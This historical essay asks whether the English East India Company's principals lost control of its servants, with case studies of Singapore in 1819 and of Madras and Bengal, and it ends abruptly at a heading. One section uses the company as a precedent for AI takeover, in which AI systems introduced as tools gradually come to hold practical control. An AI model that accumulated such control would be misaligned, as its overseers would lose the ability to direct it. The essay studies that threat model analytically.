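# Who lost control when chartered companies became rulers

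## The companies, the people they answered to, and why it matters who lost control

Chartered companies were trading companies whose charters from European states gave them a monopoly, and often powers of war and government, in a distant part of the world. The best known, the English East India Company, began in 1600 as an association of London merchants. Between the 1750s and the 1850s it became the government of a large part of India, and in 1858 the British Crown took over that role.

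Popular accounts often treat the company's conquest of Bengal, a rich province in north-east India, as the work of a firm that nobody at home controlled. Salon's *What happens when a corporation colonizes a country?* (2019), an interview with the historian William Dalrymple, contrasts the schoolbook story that an empire colonized India with one in which a corporation did. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, a working paper that compares SpaceX with the East India companies, draw the general lesson that such half-public enterprises "tend to break free of government control".

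Yet some of the people above the company's men in Bengal approved of the conquest and profited from it, which makes it hard to see them as victims. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, the nominal overlord of much of India, granted the company the diwani, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. According to Ilbert's *The Government of India* (1922), the shareholders in London clamoured for a larger dividend as soon as they heard the news. The company was in debt and its directors objected, but the dividend rose from 6 to 10 per cent in 1766 and to 12½ per cent in 1767. Parliament then capped it at 10 per cent and let the company keep its new territory for the time being in return for £400,000 a year to the state.

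### What a charter allowed

Ilbert explains the monopoly by the conditions of the time. Beyond narrow limits no international law applied, and competition in trade meant fighting. A merchant on his own could not defend himself against foreign rivals. No state could support more than one body strong enough to bargain with Asian princes, discipline its own men and drive off other Europeans.

Elizabeth I's charter of 1600 was modest. It gave the company a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan, and let it make by-laws and fine or imprison its own people. The introduction to *Charter of the East India Company*, an online extract from the text, notes that this put the English at a disadvantage to their Dutch rival, whose charter expressly allowed war and diplomacy. The English company gained most of its powers to make treaties, govern,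 judge and wage war later, in stages, although Marcuzzi and Terzi describe its charter, "first granted in 1600", as a licence to do all four.

In 1661 Charles II gave the company command of its fortresses. Its governors could now judge everyone who lived under them by English law, in both civil and criminal cases. The company could also send out warships and make peace or war with any people who were not Christians. In 1669 he granted it the port and island of Bombay for £10 a year, with authority to make laws for the inhabitants. Ilbert sees the terms of that grant as marking a trading association's change into a territorial ruler. The company gained the right to coin money at Bombay in 1677. A charter of 1683 added the power to raise armies and use martial law, but the Crown kept its sovereignty over the forts and could make war and peace itself whenever it chose "to interpose our royal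 authority".

From 1661, starting a war against an Indian ruler did not in itself breach the company's charter. The Crown had left that decision to the company, though in 1683 it expressly reserved the right to intervene. In 1689, almost seventy years before the conquest of Bengal, the company resolved that revenue deserved as much care as trade, because revenue "must make us a nation in India". Ilbert attributes the words to Sir Josiah Child, who dominated the company at the time. The resolution was not a plan of conquest, but it shows that the company's leaders in London already wanted taxable land, so it is hard to see them as simple traders whose own soldiers dragged them into government.

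Parliament became involved late. In January 1694 the House of Commons resolved that all subjects of England had an equal right to trade with the East Indies unless an Act of Parliament forbade it. The company told its agents in the East to ignore the resolution. In 1698 Parliament passed its first Act to regulate the trade, and from then on the company needed Parliament's support as well as the monarch's. Parliament granted its favour in return for loans. For the Act of 1707, which extended the monopoly to 1726, the company lent the Crown £1.2 million without interest.

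### The chain of authority

By the 1750s authority over the company's affairs ran through five levels. Parliament later added two offices, the governor-general in 1773 and the Board of Control in 1784. From the top down, with the legal powers of each:

- Crown and Parliament granted the charter, changed its terms and could end it, normally on three years' notice. Parliament could also limit the dividend. From 1784 the Crown could remove anyone who held office under the company in India.
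- The General Court was the meeting of the voting shareholders, who went by the name of proprietors. It elected the twenty-four directors and could reverse their decisions. A vote required £500 of stock until 1773 and £1,000 afterwards. In 1784 the General Court lost the power to reverse any decision of the directors that the Board of Control had approved.
- The Board of Control, from 1784, consisted of six privy councillors, ministers among them, who supervised the company's government of India. It had access to all the company's papers, could rewrite the directors' dispatches on government and revenue, and could send its own orders if the directors delayed. Secret orders went through a committee of at most three directors, who passed them on without informing the others. The Board had no appointments to give.
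- The Court of Directors ran the company from London. It appointed the governors and their councils, sent them orders, and could dismiss them. Parliament itself named the first governor-general and his council, for five years, and during that time only the king could remove them, at the directors' request.
- A governor and council ruled each of the three "presidencies", Bengal, Madras and Bombay. They decided by majority vote, commanded the servants under them and answered only to the company in London. From 1773 the head of the Bengal government was governor-general. He and his council could suspend the government of Madras or Bombay for starting a war without their consent, unless the danger was immediate or the company had sent special orders.
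- The servants were the company's employees abroad. The civilians rose from writer (a junior clerk) through factor and senior factor to merchant; the rest were the officers and soldiers of its army.

The system worked differently in practice. Philips (1940) found in *The East India Company 1784-1834* that ministers usually chose the governor-general, although the law gave the nomination to the directors, whose right shrank to something like a veto. But nine-tenths of the Indian business that London handled began in the directors' offices, though the Board could rewrite it. The proprietors' elections were less competitive than the rules suggested. The directors in office circulated a list of recommended names each year, and opponents tried to defeat that list only three times between 1784 and 1834, failing each time.

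The levels also shared members. Of the 110 men who served as directors between 1784 and 1833, Philips counts 45 who sat in Parliament, and usually another 60 to 100 members of Parliament held company stock. A vote in the Commons on the company's affairs was therefore partly a vote by its owners and managers, which complicates the question of whether Parliament lost control of the company.

The company also answered to the Mughal emperor, who was outside the London chain of authority. It held the diwani from him, and in law it collected the revenue of Bengal as his officer. Ilbert describes how the company used its two sources of authority against each other. When British law stood in the way of some proceeding, the company could justify it by the emperor's grant.

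The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, answered to the States-General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, as the English company answered to Crown and Parliament. Its equivalent of the Court of Directors was a board of seventeen directors, and a governor-general and council at Batavia, now Jakarta, commanded its employees in Asia.

### Why servants abroad could act on their own

Political scientists describe such relations in terms of principals and agents. An agent acts on behalf of a principal, which is entitled to direct it. The same party can be both. The directors were agents of the proprietors and principals of the governor in Calcutta, who was in turn a principal to his clerks and colonels.

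Nicholas Anderson, in *Inadvertent Expansion*, applies the idea to territory seized by people on the edges of a state or empire without the capital's authority. An agent becomes a problem only when he knows things the principal does not and the two want different things. Both conditions arise easily on the frontier. A minister has to think about the whole empire, the other great powers and domestic politics, and usually prefers to wait. The man on the spot sees one border every day, so its dangers and opportunities look urgent to him. He also writes the reports on which the minister must rely.

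Low pay widened the gap between the company's aims and those of its servants. Early in the eighteenth century a writer with five years' service received £10 a year and a member of council £80. Servants made their fortunes from private trade, bribes and extortion, so a change of ruler in Bengal could enrich them whatever it did to the company's accounts. People in London understood those accounts poorly. In 1767 shareholders and ministers were dividing up what they took to be enormous profits. Five years later the directors had to admit that they were £1,293,000 short of the next three months' payments.

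Anderson considers three ways a principal might control its agents: choosing them more carefully, punishing disobedience, and watching them more closely. Careful selection works poorly because a large empire has too many distant and unattractive posts to fill. Punishment is difficult because the public at home often rallies to a conqueror. Distance prevented close supervision because messages took so long. In 1852, when a British commodore set off a war in Burma on his own initiative, a message from London and its reply took about four months. A century earlier, when letters between London and Calcutta went by sailing ship round the Cape, an exchange commonly took a year or more. Michael Hicks Beach, the colonial secretary in 1879, said of the official who was about to conquer Zululand: "I cannot really control him without a telegraph."

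Offices in London added further delays. Philips found that the company's staff rarely took less than six months to draft a reply to India, and that the Board of Control then usually kept the draft for another three or four. By 1807 the correspondence was two years behind. In 1829 the company conceded to the president of the Board that, except on general policy and personal cases, instructions seldom reached India "before the time for acting upon them is gone by". It maintained that its judgments of past conduct still served as rules for the future. Although the company was defending its own slow office, its point is fair. Given these delays, a governor who acted before his orders arrived had not disobeyed them, and a long silence from London did not necessarily mean consent.

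The main dates in the company's passage from trade to government are these:

- 1600: Elizabeth I grants the first charter.
- 1661: Charles II adds command of fortresses, courts, and war against non-Christian peoples.
- 1698: Parliament passes its first Act on the East India trade and allows a rival company, which merges with the old one by 1709.
- 1757: Robert Clive, commanding the company's troops, wins the battle of Plassey in Bengal.
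- 1765: The Mughal emperor grants the diwani.
- 1773: Parliament creates the office of governor-general.
- 1784: Parliament creates the Board of Control.
- 1813: Parliament opens the India trade to other British merchants and leaves the company its monopoly of trade with China.
- 1833: Parliament ends the company's trade, so that only its government remains.
- 1858: The Crown takes over the government of India.

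### Whose control the precedent is about

The company has lately also served as a precedent for artificial intelligence that escapes human control. James Miller (2026), in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a catalogue of historical parallels for the dangers of superintelligent AI, calls its rise "a natural template" for AI systems that people introduce as tools for logistics, trade or finance. Such systems might manage so much of what a society depends on that practical control passes to them without any single dramatic coup. In Miller's account, the company started with narrow commercial goals, gained an army, taxes and laws, and made the local states of India serve its profits.

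Miller names Indian states as the losers, but they had not created the company and, apart from the emperor's grants, had no right to direct it. The people who introduce an AI system as a tool are more like the monarchs who issued the charters, the proprietors who put up the money and the directors who wrote the orders. Miller's account leaves open whether any of them lost control, and the company's end gives some reason to doubt that the state did, at least permanently. According to Common Dreams, Dalrymple, who likens today's large technology firms to the company, says the government stepped in after the Indian rebellion of 1857 because it feared that the company's greed would cost Britain its most valuable colony. The Crown took over the company's army and possessions.

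The company's relevance to AI depends on who lost control. If the company ruined the states around it while doing roughly what its owners and its government wanted, it is a precedent for powerful AI that serves its makers at other people's expense. It is a precedent for AI that its makers cannot stop only if the directors, the proprietors or the Crown gave orders, saw their agents defy them, and could not undo the result.

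## How to tell whether a given party lost control

The same conquest can be obedience towards one master and defiance towards another, so each party that might have lost control needs a verdict of its own. Six questions, put to one party at a time, lead to it:

1. What gave the party authority over the agent? A charter, a statute, a power of appointment or a ruler's grant will do. A party without any such right may have suffered from the act, but the agent did not owe it obedience.
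2. What did the party want at the time? The best evidence is what it wrote or voted before it heard of the act, including its treatment of similar acts.
3. What did it order, forbid or leave open?
4. Did the agent act against an order, or only against a wish? A wish counts only if the agent knew of it.
5. Could the party have learned of the act, and stopped or undone it? The answer depends on dates: when the agent acted, when the news arrived, and how long a reply took.
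6. Did the party accept the result, and did it do so freely or because reversal had become too costly?

A common mistake is to ask whether a country lost control instead of whether a particular office did. The usual sign is a sentence in which "Britain" or "the company" wanted or decided something. Checking who signed the relevant letter helps identify the office.

Another mistake is to infer from an outcome that a party wanted it. A sign of this mistake is that all the evidence for the wish dates from after the success. Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion* gives a good reason to distrust such evidence. Leaders who keep territory they never ordered anyone to take tend to justify it with arguments they would hardly have made beforehand, and they often try to hide that they had not planned it.

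Disavowals can make a government seem to have lost control when it had not. A minister facing an angry foreign government has good reason to say that he never wanted the territory. His regret is suspect if he expresses it only to the injured party, writes differently in private, and does not withdraw from the territory.

Vague instructions are the hardest to judge, because the agent's admirers read them as permission and his critics read them as a prohibition. It helps to separate what the principal authorised from the conditions it attached, and then check whether the agent knew that a condition had not been met. A principal that is deliberately vague so that it can take the gains and deny responsibility for the risks has left the decision to its agent.

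### The three verdicts

- **Kept control**: the principal ordered the act, or knowingly left the decision to the agent. Later regret does not change this.
- **Bypassed**: the agent acted without the principal's authority, and the principal accepted the result although it could have undone it.
- **Lost control**: the agent acted against the principal's orders or known wishes, and the principal could not undo the result at a cost it could bear.

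If an agent defies a direct order, and the principal could reverse the act but prefers to keep the gain, the agent has only bypassed the principal, who has not lost control. If the principal does reverse the act, there is no acquisition left to judge, but the reversal helps show what that principal could do on other occasions.

"Unclear" is the right verdict when the evidence on a deciding question is missing or conflicting. It fits a party that gave no order, left no evidence of its wishes and could not have undone the act. Silence from London often warrants the same verdict, because replies from there were so slow.

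The hardest thing to judge is which consequences a principal could bear, and its own conduct is the best guide. If it offered to give the territory up, or had recently given up something similar, it presumably thought the consequences bearable. If it ordered a withdrawal but backed down for fear of a war, a bankruptcy or the fall of a ministry, it probably did not.

### Two published definitions

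Anderson calls expansion intentional when the central leadership plans and orders it, and inadvertent when people on the periphery plan it and carry it out without the leadership's authority. Inadvertent expansion has two steps. First, someone on the periphery takes territory without orders or permission, or against direct orders. Then the leaders in the capital learn of it and decide whether to accept it. If they accept, the territory joins the state or empire. If they refuse, they tell their agent to give the land back or fend for himself.

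Three pressures favour acceptance. The agent has already spent the money and lost the lives that the conquest required, politicians and the public rally to their countrymen, and retreat looks dishonourable. The main pressure against it is the danger of economic isolation, war with a regional power, or a clash with another great power.

Anderson's account fits the questions about orders and acceptance well, and its three pressures are a useful checklist for whether an acceptance was free. It fits the East India Company less well because of how it defines the capital. Anderson counts the head of state or government and the ministers for defence, foreign affairs and the colonies as leaders, and members of chartered companies as agents. His account would therefore not distinguish a war that the directors had ordered without telling ministers from one that a colonel had started on his own. His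 label also does not distinguish agents who had no orders from agents who defied them, or territory that leaders were glad to keep from territory that they did not dare return.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of goals instead of territory, as the ability to choose achievable goals that would not come about by themselves and then achieve them reliably. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues wrote the paper because discussions of AI escaping human control seldom say what control is, but they meant the definition to fit any person or organisation. Control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. In the paper's example, a delivery company wants its parcels to arrive on time, and the driver decides how to drive. The company does not control the driving and does not need to, provided that the driver's aims agree with its own where they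 overlap.

They define control with a simple formula. Let *g* be a goal and *s* a system, meaning the people and other means that a party uses to pursue it. The function *f*(*g*, *s*) gives "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. A party is in control of *g* if it has access to some system for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. The answer can be "yes" for one goal and "no" for another, even when one is a step towards the other. A board of directors might control its trade with China but not a frontier in India.

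Because of that distinction, which Anderson's scheme does not allow for, a verdict should name both the party and what it lost control of. But Chin and colleagues do not ask whether a party had any right to command. An Indian ruler whose province the company seized lost control in their sense, although the company's officers had never been his agents. Their definition is therefore more useful for identifying who was harmed, and less useful for identifying who was disobeyed. Reliability is also hard to judge from a single event, and they leave the standard for it to the context. A verdict on a single acquisition must therefore still be based on the orders and the dates.

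### Singapore, 1819

In 1814 Britain agreed to return most of the colonies it had taken from the Dutch during the wars with France, largely because it wanted a strong Netherlands on France's northern border. Stamford Raffles, who had governed Java during the British occupation, hoped to limit the Dutch recovery. By 1818 he was the company's lieutenant-governor at Bencoolen, on Sumatra, where he had already tried to extend British influence at Dutch expense, but the governor-general in Calcutta had disowned those ventures. *The First Contest for Singapore 1819-1824* (Marks, 1959) traces what happened next through both sides' letters and instructions.

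Late in 1818 Raffles went to Calcutta and won over the governor-general, Lord Hastings, by arguing that the Dutch would soon command the sea route to China. On 28 November Hastings's government told him to secure a station beyond Malacca, at the southern entrance to the straits. It preferred the port of Rhio, but he was to keep away if the Dutch were already there. A week later it allowed him, as a fallback, to come to terms with the Sultan of Johore. It admitted that it knew little about Johore and told him to make inquiries first. It also warned him that the Dutch might claim authority there, and said it did not want to contest such a claim.

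On the day of the first instructions, the Dutch had signed a treaty at Rhio that made the reigning sultan a vassal of their king. Before Raffles sailed from Penang, it was reported there that the Dutch held Rhio, Lingen, Johore and Pahang. He sailed anyway and landed on 29 January 1819 at Singapore, an island belonging to Johore. Since the reigning sultan was under Dutch supervision, Raffles paid two men 500 dollars each to fetch the sultan's elder brother, whom he recognised as the rightful ruler, although six years earlier he had recognised the reigning sultan. On 6 February he signed a treaty that let the company keep a trading post on the island in return for 8,000 Spanish dollars a year to the new sultan and the local chief.

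#### The governor-general in Calcutta

Hastings was Raffles's superior and had given him a written commission. The instructions show that Hastings wanted a station that commanded the southern entrance, without a quarrel with the Dutch.

Raffles's defenders can point to his permission to treat with Johor. The catalogue of the National Archives of Singapore, under *Foreign Secret Cons. 5 Dec 1818 No. 3 & K.W*, lists a letter in which Calcutta told the Sultan of Johor that Raffles was coming to make arrangements with him. Marks stresses the condition attached to that permission, and concludes that Raffles should have stayed away because all four places were reportedly in Dutch hands. Raffles had permission, but he also had good reason to think that its condition had not been met. He therefore breached an order, though not a general ban on founding a post.

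Hastings could not have stopped the landing. On 20 February, three weeks after it, he wrote to Penang that Raffles was to desist if he had not yet obtained a post. Undoing it would have been easier. John Bannerman, the governor of Penang, thought Raffles had trespassed on the Dutch sphere. He refused to reinforce the settlement and proposed persuading its commander to leave. Hastings could have agreed, but he rebuked Bannerman for deserting a fellow countryman.

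Lord Hastings's private letters to Lord Bathurst, a minister in London, in the spring of 1819 suggest that he had not lost control of Raffles, even though his government told the Dutch governor-general that June that the occupation of Singapore was a source of "unfeigned regret". Hastings had doubts about Raffles's legal case. But he thought the station extremely important for British shipping, expected the argument with the Dutch to last many months, and observed that "in the mean time, we are in possession."

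The verdict for Hastings is *bypassed*. He got the station he had wanted along with the quarrel he had tried to avoid, and he accepted both when he could have refused both. Some historians would put him closer to *kept control*. *Raffles and Hastings* (Bastin, 2014) publishes the two men's private letters to correct the neglect of Hastings's part in the founding and, according to the ScholarVox catalogue, credits him with deciding to set up a post at the southern entrance. Marks calls him a reluctant and largely unintentional sponsor. Both descriptions can be true, because Hastings decided to set up a post and Raffles chose to put it where the Dutch had a claim.

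#### The directors in London

The directors employed both men. The evidence of the directors' earlier wishes is general. In March 1819, five months before the news reached London, George Canning, the minister at the head of the Board of Control, told the Commons that the company's instructions had been "uniformly adverse to schemes of aggrandizement". He was defending the company in public, which weakens his testimony, but he could not have tailored it to Singapore. His statement does not show what the directors thought of a trading post on the way to China, which was a smaller matter than a conquest and useful to their most valuable trade.

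The directors had given no order about Singapore, so nobody had disobeyed one. Hastings had acted first and meant to explain later. The news had reached London by mid-August 1819, more than six months after the landing, and the directors could then have pressed for withdrawal.

In January 1820 the Secret Committee, the three directors who passed on the Board of Control's secret orders, praised Hastings's firm letter to the Dutch and told him to keep to the same tone. Because of the committee's role, the directors' signatures do not prove whether the opinion was theirs or the Board's. The advice of four senior directors whom Canning consulted early that year is better evidence of what directors thought. According to Philips, they advised that Singapore was essential to the safety of the China trade, but the Board's secretary recalled in 1822 that they had named several places, any of which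 might do. One of the four, Charles Grant, told a Lords committee in July 1820 that Singapore was the best station then within Britain's command, though a site deeper in the archipelago would be better still.

The directors were also *bypassed*. Those whom Canning consulted saw that the place was useful, and nothing suggests that they felt trapped into keeping it.

#### The ministers

Ministers had authority through the Board of Control and their conduct of foreign policy. They wanted a friendly Netherlands, and in January 1819, before anyone in London could have known of Singapore, Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, told the Dutch ambassador that Raffles was going too far. Ministers also did not want the Dutch to hold every strongpoint on the route to China, but Castlereagh's clearest statement of this dates from 13 August 1819, when news of Singapore had probably arrived, so it is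 weaker evidence of what they wanted beforehand.

London had not authorised Raffles' landing at Singapore. On 14 August Canning wrote to Hastings that the acquisition was likely to prove "not a little embarrassing". He disavowed anything Raffles had done beyond his legal powers, but put off deciding on Singapore until he knew more. According to BiblioAsia's *Raffles' Political Manoeuvres*, Hastings was still waiting for London's decision late that year.

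The ministers' private papers show how open the question was. A paper probably written at the Board of Control in late 1819 expressed fear that an impartial inquiry would find the Dutch in the right. It also warned that the company's interest in the dispute might not be the same as the public's, which is a good reason not to speak of what "Britain" wanted. In July 1820 Canning offered to give up Singapore if the Dutch would cede the tin-producing island of Banca. The Dutch negotiators, who had orders to get the British out, refused. Four days later he proposed to withdraw only if an inquiry by the governor-general upheld the Dutch case, and they refused that too.

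Eighteen months after the landing, the responsible minister still thought Britain could withdraw if it got enough in return, though it was coming to expect more. Canning told the Dutch that the British public had begun to care about Singapore, and Marks suspects that the directors' committee talked him out of exchanging it for Banca. The treaty of 1824 left Singapore to Britain. The ministers were *bypassed*, but they accepted the outcome mostly by choice.

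Canning's 1824 speech to the Commons is the best example of inferring a wish from an outcome. He said that ever since he first dealt with Indian affairs, people had pointed out Singapore to him as the one thing needed to complete the British Empire in India. But he had taken over the Board in 1816, almost three years before Raffles landed, and in 1820 he had tried to trade the island away. Taken alone, the speech suggests that ministers had wanted Singapore all along.

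Raffles acquired Singapore without London's prior authority, as Anderson says, but Anderson leaves out his commission from Calcutta. That commission partly authorised the landing, and no principal above Raffles lost control of the result.

### When the principal always accepts

All three parties kept Singapore, which raises an objection to the whole method. If a principal could have refused the results and never did, they presumably suited it, and it is hard to see what control it lost.

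This is a strong argument against counting every unauthorised conquest as an escape, and it is why *bypassed* is a separate verdict. But it depends on whether the principal could have said no, and the natural test is whether it ever did. Hastings had disowned Raffles's gains at Padang, in the Lampongs and at Palembang, and in July 1819 his government entirely disapproved of a mission Raffles had sent to Pahang, so his acceptance of Singapore was a choice. Governments elsewhere refused too. Anderson mentions that in 1835 the British colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, gave up his agents' claims in the Transkei, in southern Africa, and that in 1893 the United States declined Hawaii after one of its own consular officials had helped to organise a coup there. He also notes that refusals are hard to find, because most histories leave out land that nobody kept. An unbroken record of acceptance may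 therefore partly reflect what historians chose to record.

A principal may approve of everything its agents do and still not control them. Chin and colleagues exclude goals that would be met anyway. Wanting the sun to rise, for example, does not give anyone control over it. A principal whose wishes always shift to match what its agents have done is in much the same position. But Chin and colleagues also count the ability to change goals as part of control, so a change of mind after good news does not by itself show that the principal lost control. The test is whether the principal would have responded differently to bad news or a worse bargain.

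Sometimes a company's leaders make it hard for their government to refuse them. When Cecil Rhodes set out to take what became Rhodesia in 1890, he recruited young men from influential families so that the British government would feel obliged to rescue them if the expedition went wrong. If a government approves something under such pressure, against its known wishes, its approval is a sign that it has lost control.

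A principal that freely accepts the gains each time it is bypassed can still lose control over time, which judging each case separately would miss. Agents who expect support from home take risks they would otherwise avoid. The principal may be content with every result and later find that its orders no longer deter anyone. Refusing the gains may not prevent this if the agent keeps his post. Calcutta made Raffles give up his gains on Sumatra but left him in office, and he founded Singapore on the next expedition it gave him.

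## Did the directors in London lose control of their servants in India?

The directors employed the men who conquered Bengal, so they had the clearest claim to their obedience. Many of the directors' letters survive, so historians can often tell what they wanted before they knew how a venture had turned out. The directors tried repeatedly to stop their servants from taking money and trading privileges in Bengal, and mostly failed. They made much less effort to prevent territorial conquest, and had themselves ordered an attempt at it seventy years before Plassey.

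### The war the directors ordered, 1686 to 1690

In 1681 the directors wrote that all war was "contrary to our constitution as well as our interest". Five years later they were at war with the Mughal Empire. The company claimed that old grants exempted it from customs duties in Bengal. Mughal officials demanded the duties anyway and stopped the company's boats to collect tolls and bribes, some of which Mughal law forbade.

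The idea of using force came from India. *Sir Josiah Child and the East India Company*, a thesis on the man who dominated the company in these years, describes how Job Charnock, a senior servant in Bengal, and some ships' captains urged the directors to seize an island in the Ganges delta. In 1683 the directors hesitated because they worried that it would take a long time to recover the cost, that the emperor might seize the company's goods at Surat, its main port in western India, and that the Dutch might exploit the quarrel. They considered taking Chittagong, a port in eastern Bengal, but put off the decision. The thesis links the delay partly to English politics, because the company relied on Charles II, who was struggling with his opponents in Parliament. After James II came to the throne in 1685 with a friendly Parliament, Child's group felt free to fight.

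The historian Bruce Lenman describes the campaign in *Aurangzeb versus the East India Company* (History Today). London sent ten ships and six companies of infantry, with a commission from the king and orders to capture and fortify Chittagong and then attack Dacca, the provincial capital. Three of the ships never arrived. In October 1686 Charnock drove the Mughal troops out of Hugli, the river port where he was based, but stayed to negotiate with local officials instead of going on to Chittagong. The viceroy's army chased him downriver to an island where most of his remaining men died of fever. A second commander, Captain Heath, bombarded the town of Balasore, decided against attacking Chittagong, and took all the English in Bengal to Madras. In the west, a Mughal force besieged the company in Bombay Castle. The emperor let the English trade again in February 1690, in return for an apology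 and a fine of 150,000 rupees, about £15,000.

In this war the directors were the aggressive party, and their men in India held back. Charnock and Heath both departed from their orders by acting more cautiously than they had been told to, and the council at Madras was by then begging London to stop the fighting.

Whether the directors wanted land is less certain. Lenman thinks they had decided to trade from fortified ports under their own absolute authority, and he sees no reason to believe that a victory would have had different results from Clive's. The thesis on Child questions whether territory was the aim. The company did not try to take Masulipatam, a valuable port that the Mughals held only loosely, and Heath had only 308 men to fight the Mughal empire. On this view, the directors wanted to frighten officials into granting better terms. That is hard to reconcile with the orders about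 Chittagong, or with a 1687 letter in which the directors hoped to found a "large, well-grounded, sure English dominion in India for all time to come", although a fortified port is much smaller than a province.

### Paying servants with permission to trade

By 1680 the company had given up trading between Asian ports and left that business to its employees, whose profits made up for their low pay. In *Lord Clive's Speech* (1772), which defended his conduct to the House of Commons, Clive put a councillor's salary in Bengal at scarcely £300 a year and the cost of living there at £3,000 or more.

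Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, argues that private trade and the threat of dismissal together enforced servants' contracts. A servant used the company's resources for both its business and his own. If the directors dismissed him, he lost his private business along with his post. Hejeebu concludes that salaries and the bonds servants gave before they were hired did little to enforce the contracts.

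The argument implies that a servant does better to obey as long as *G* < *pV*, where *G* is what he gains by breaking an order, *p* is the chance that the directors find out and dismiss him, and *V* is the value of the future trade he would then lose. Distance makes *p* small, but a large *V* can compensate. The system fails when *G* is large enough to retire on, and after 1757 a councillor could gain that much from one change of ruler in Bengal.

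Casas-Arce and Hejeebu (2004), in *Job design and the benefits of private trade*, go further and treat the servants' freedom as part of the design. In their model, when employees care about their reputations, discretion can strengthen their incentives and help an employer avoid hiring people of low ability. They use the model to explain the employment of both American university teachers and the company's servants.

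Some directors preferred not to know about their servants' private trade. In 1726 Edward Harrison, a director who had been governor of Madras, wrote to a man in India that "in strictness I ought not to know" about trade that breached the man's covenants, the contracts that servants signed with the company. Mentz (2018), in *Merchants and States*, a study of Madras, quotes the letter as a sign of how the company accommodated private business. To that extent, the directors had left private trade to their servants.

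The ships' captains are a different case, because the directors did try to stop them. The company hired its ships and paid the owners for delays, so a captain who lingered in the East to trade for himself cost it money. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, reconstructed the routes of 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833, mostly from logs and journals. No captain recorded his own misconduct, so Erikson and Bearman inferred it from the route. They counted a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in the East longer than that season's average and returned to a port it had already visited, in a loop of more than two ports.

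Of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764, 288 (27 per cent) met both conditions. Erikson and Bearman checked the measure against the captains' careers, since a captain trading for himself needed to know the local markets. Captains who already knew at least four of the regions on their route made 41 of the voyages, and 27 of those (66 per cent) looked like private trade. Captains who knew none of the regions made 303 voyages, and 79 of those (26 per cent) looked like private trade. The measure is still indirect, because bad weather or a missing cargo could also make a voyage long and roundabout.

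They then removed the private voyages from the map of the company's routes, and compared the result with a map from which they had removed the same number of other voyages to the same destinations. Without the private voyages, the network of the 1710s and 1720s split into two unconnected parts. The captains had connected the markets of Asia, which later benefited the company greatly. The directors had not wanted them to do this and kept demanding "quick despatch", and charges for delay probably took as much as 36 per cent of the profits in some seasons. Because the shipowners sold the captaincies, the directors had little power over the captains until they reformed that practice in the 1780s. The company profited from voyages that the directors had failed to prevent, so the profit is not evidence that they controlled the captains.

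These figures cover only captains. Erikson and Bearman exclude the servants who lived in India, whose trade they consider more important for the later growth of British rule.

### The quarrel over Madras, 1746

After 1709 the company tightened its rules, forbidding servants to take private capital out to India and restricting their trade with London. William Monson, who reached Madras in 1725 and rose to second place on its council, was among those who evaded the rules. In 1729 he told his brother how to send silver out with the ships and warned him not to let the directors find out. Mentz argues that the restrictions destroyed an old understanding between London and Madras, and that servants afterwards felt less bound by their orders.

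The servants also felt neglected. When a Maratha army threatened Madras, they asked London for help with their defences and got neither soldiers nor enough money. After war broke out between Britain and France in 1744, Dupleix, the French governor at Pondicherry, proposed that the two companies stay at peace in the Indian Ocean. Nicholas Morse, the governor of Madras, replied that he had no authority to agree. The directors had already asked the government for a naval squadron, but it sailed away after its commander died. The French took Madras in September 1746.

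Morse's council agreed to buy Madras back for 1,100,000 pagodas, about £481,000, if the directors accepted the terms. Dupleix cancelled the agreement before they could decide. The private merchants had handed the French commander 88,000 pagodas for himself, without asking for a receipt. Britain recovered Madras by treaty in 1748.

The directors accused their servants of cowardice and considered prosecuting them. Monson answered that the town was lost because of greed in London. He wrote that the directors had raised the dividend from 7 to 8 per cent when they should have cut it to 6 and spent the difference on defence. Neither side was impartial, since Monson had lost his fortune and the directors had a share price to protect. But on both accounts, the directors decided how much to spend and the servants had to accept the decision. The directors had therefore not lost control of the servants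 who surrendered the town to the French.

As trade declined, the Madras servants lent heavily to the Nawab of Arcot, who ruled the surrounding country, and accepted presents from him. They could recover their money only if he kept his lands. According to Mentz, British operations around Madras therefore came to depend on protecting the nawab, and his creditors extended his territory with or without London's consent.

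### Bengal, 1756 to 1765

In June 1756 the Nawab of Bengal, Siraj-ud-Daula, captured Calcutta. The directors in London did not hear of it until about mid-1757. An expedition to recover the town sailed from Madras in October 1756 with instructions written by the Madras council. The council wanted the company's privileges restored and its losses repaid, and it suggested an alliance with anyone in Bengal who resented the nawab or had a claim to his throne.

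Clive, who commanded the troops, made a bargain with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals. Monckton Jones (1918) sets out the terms in *Warren Hastings in Bengal 1772-1774*. The company promised to help Mir Jafar to the throne and to defend him against all enemies. He promised ten million rupees (more than £1 million) to the company and another 7.7 million rupees to the English, Indian and Armenian inhabitants of Calcutta. The company also got land around the town. After Plassey, Mir Jafar became nawab and the company had the only reliable army in Bengal.

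So a company council backed the plot. The directors had not, but nobody disobeyed them, because they had given no orders about it. When news of the victory reached them in 1758, they made Clive governor and kept what he had won.

#### Presents

Mir Jafar rewarded individuals as well. Clive received about £234,000, and later an income from land of about £27,000 a year. The Calcutta council soon found that it could profit again by changing the ruler. In 1760 it replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave the company districts worth between £600,000 and £700,000 a year and gave presents to the councillors. It restored Mir Jafar in 1763, and when he died in February 1765 it installed his young son. The Commons committee of 1772-73 found proof or admission of £2,169,665 in presents between 1757 and 1766, not counting Clive's income from land.

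In 1764 the directors drew up new covenants that barred servants from keeping valuable presents without the company's consent. The documents had reached Calcutta by January 1765, so distance does not excuse the councillors. They left the covenants unsigned, and in the following weeks they and their associates took about £139,000 from the new nawab.

Clive returned as governor in May 1765 and made the servants sign the covenants, though he had little faith in them. He told the Commons that the nawab had become "no more than a banker for the Company's servants", who could draw on him whenever they liked. Clive's remedy was to take the whole revenue for the company, so that the nawab would have nothing to give them.

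#### The inland trade and the war with Mir Qasim

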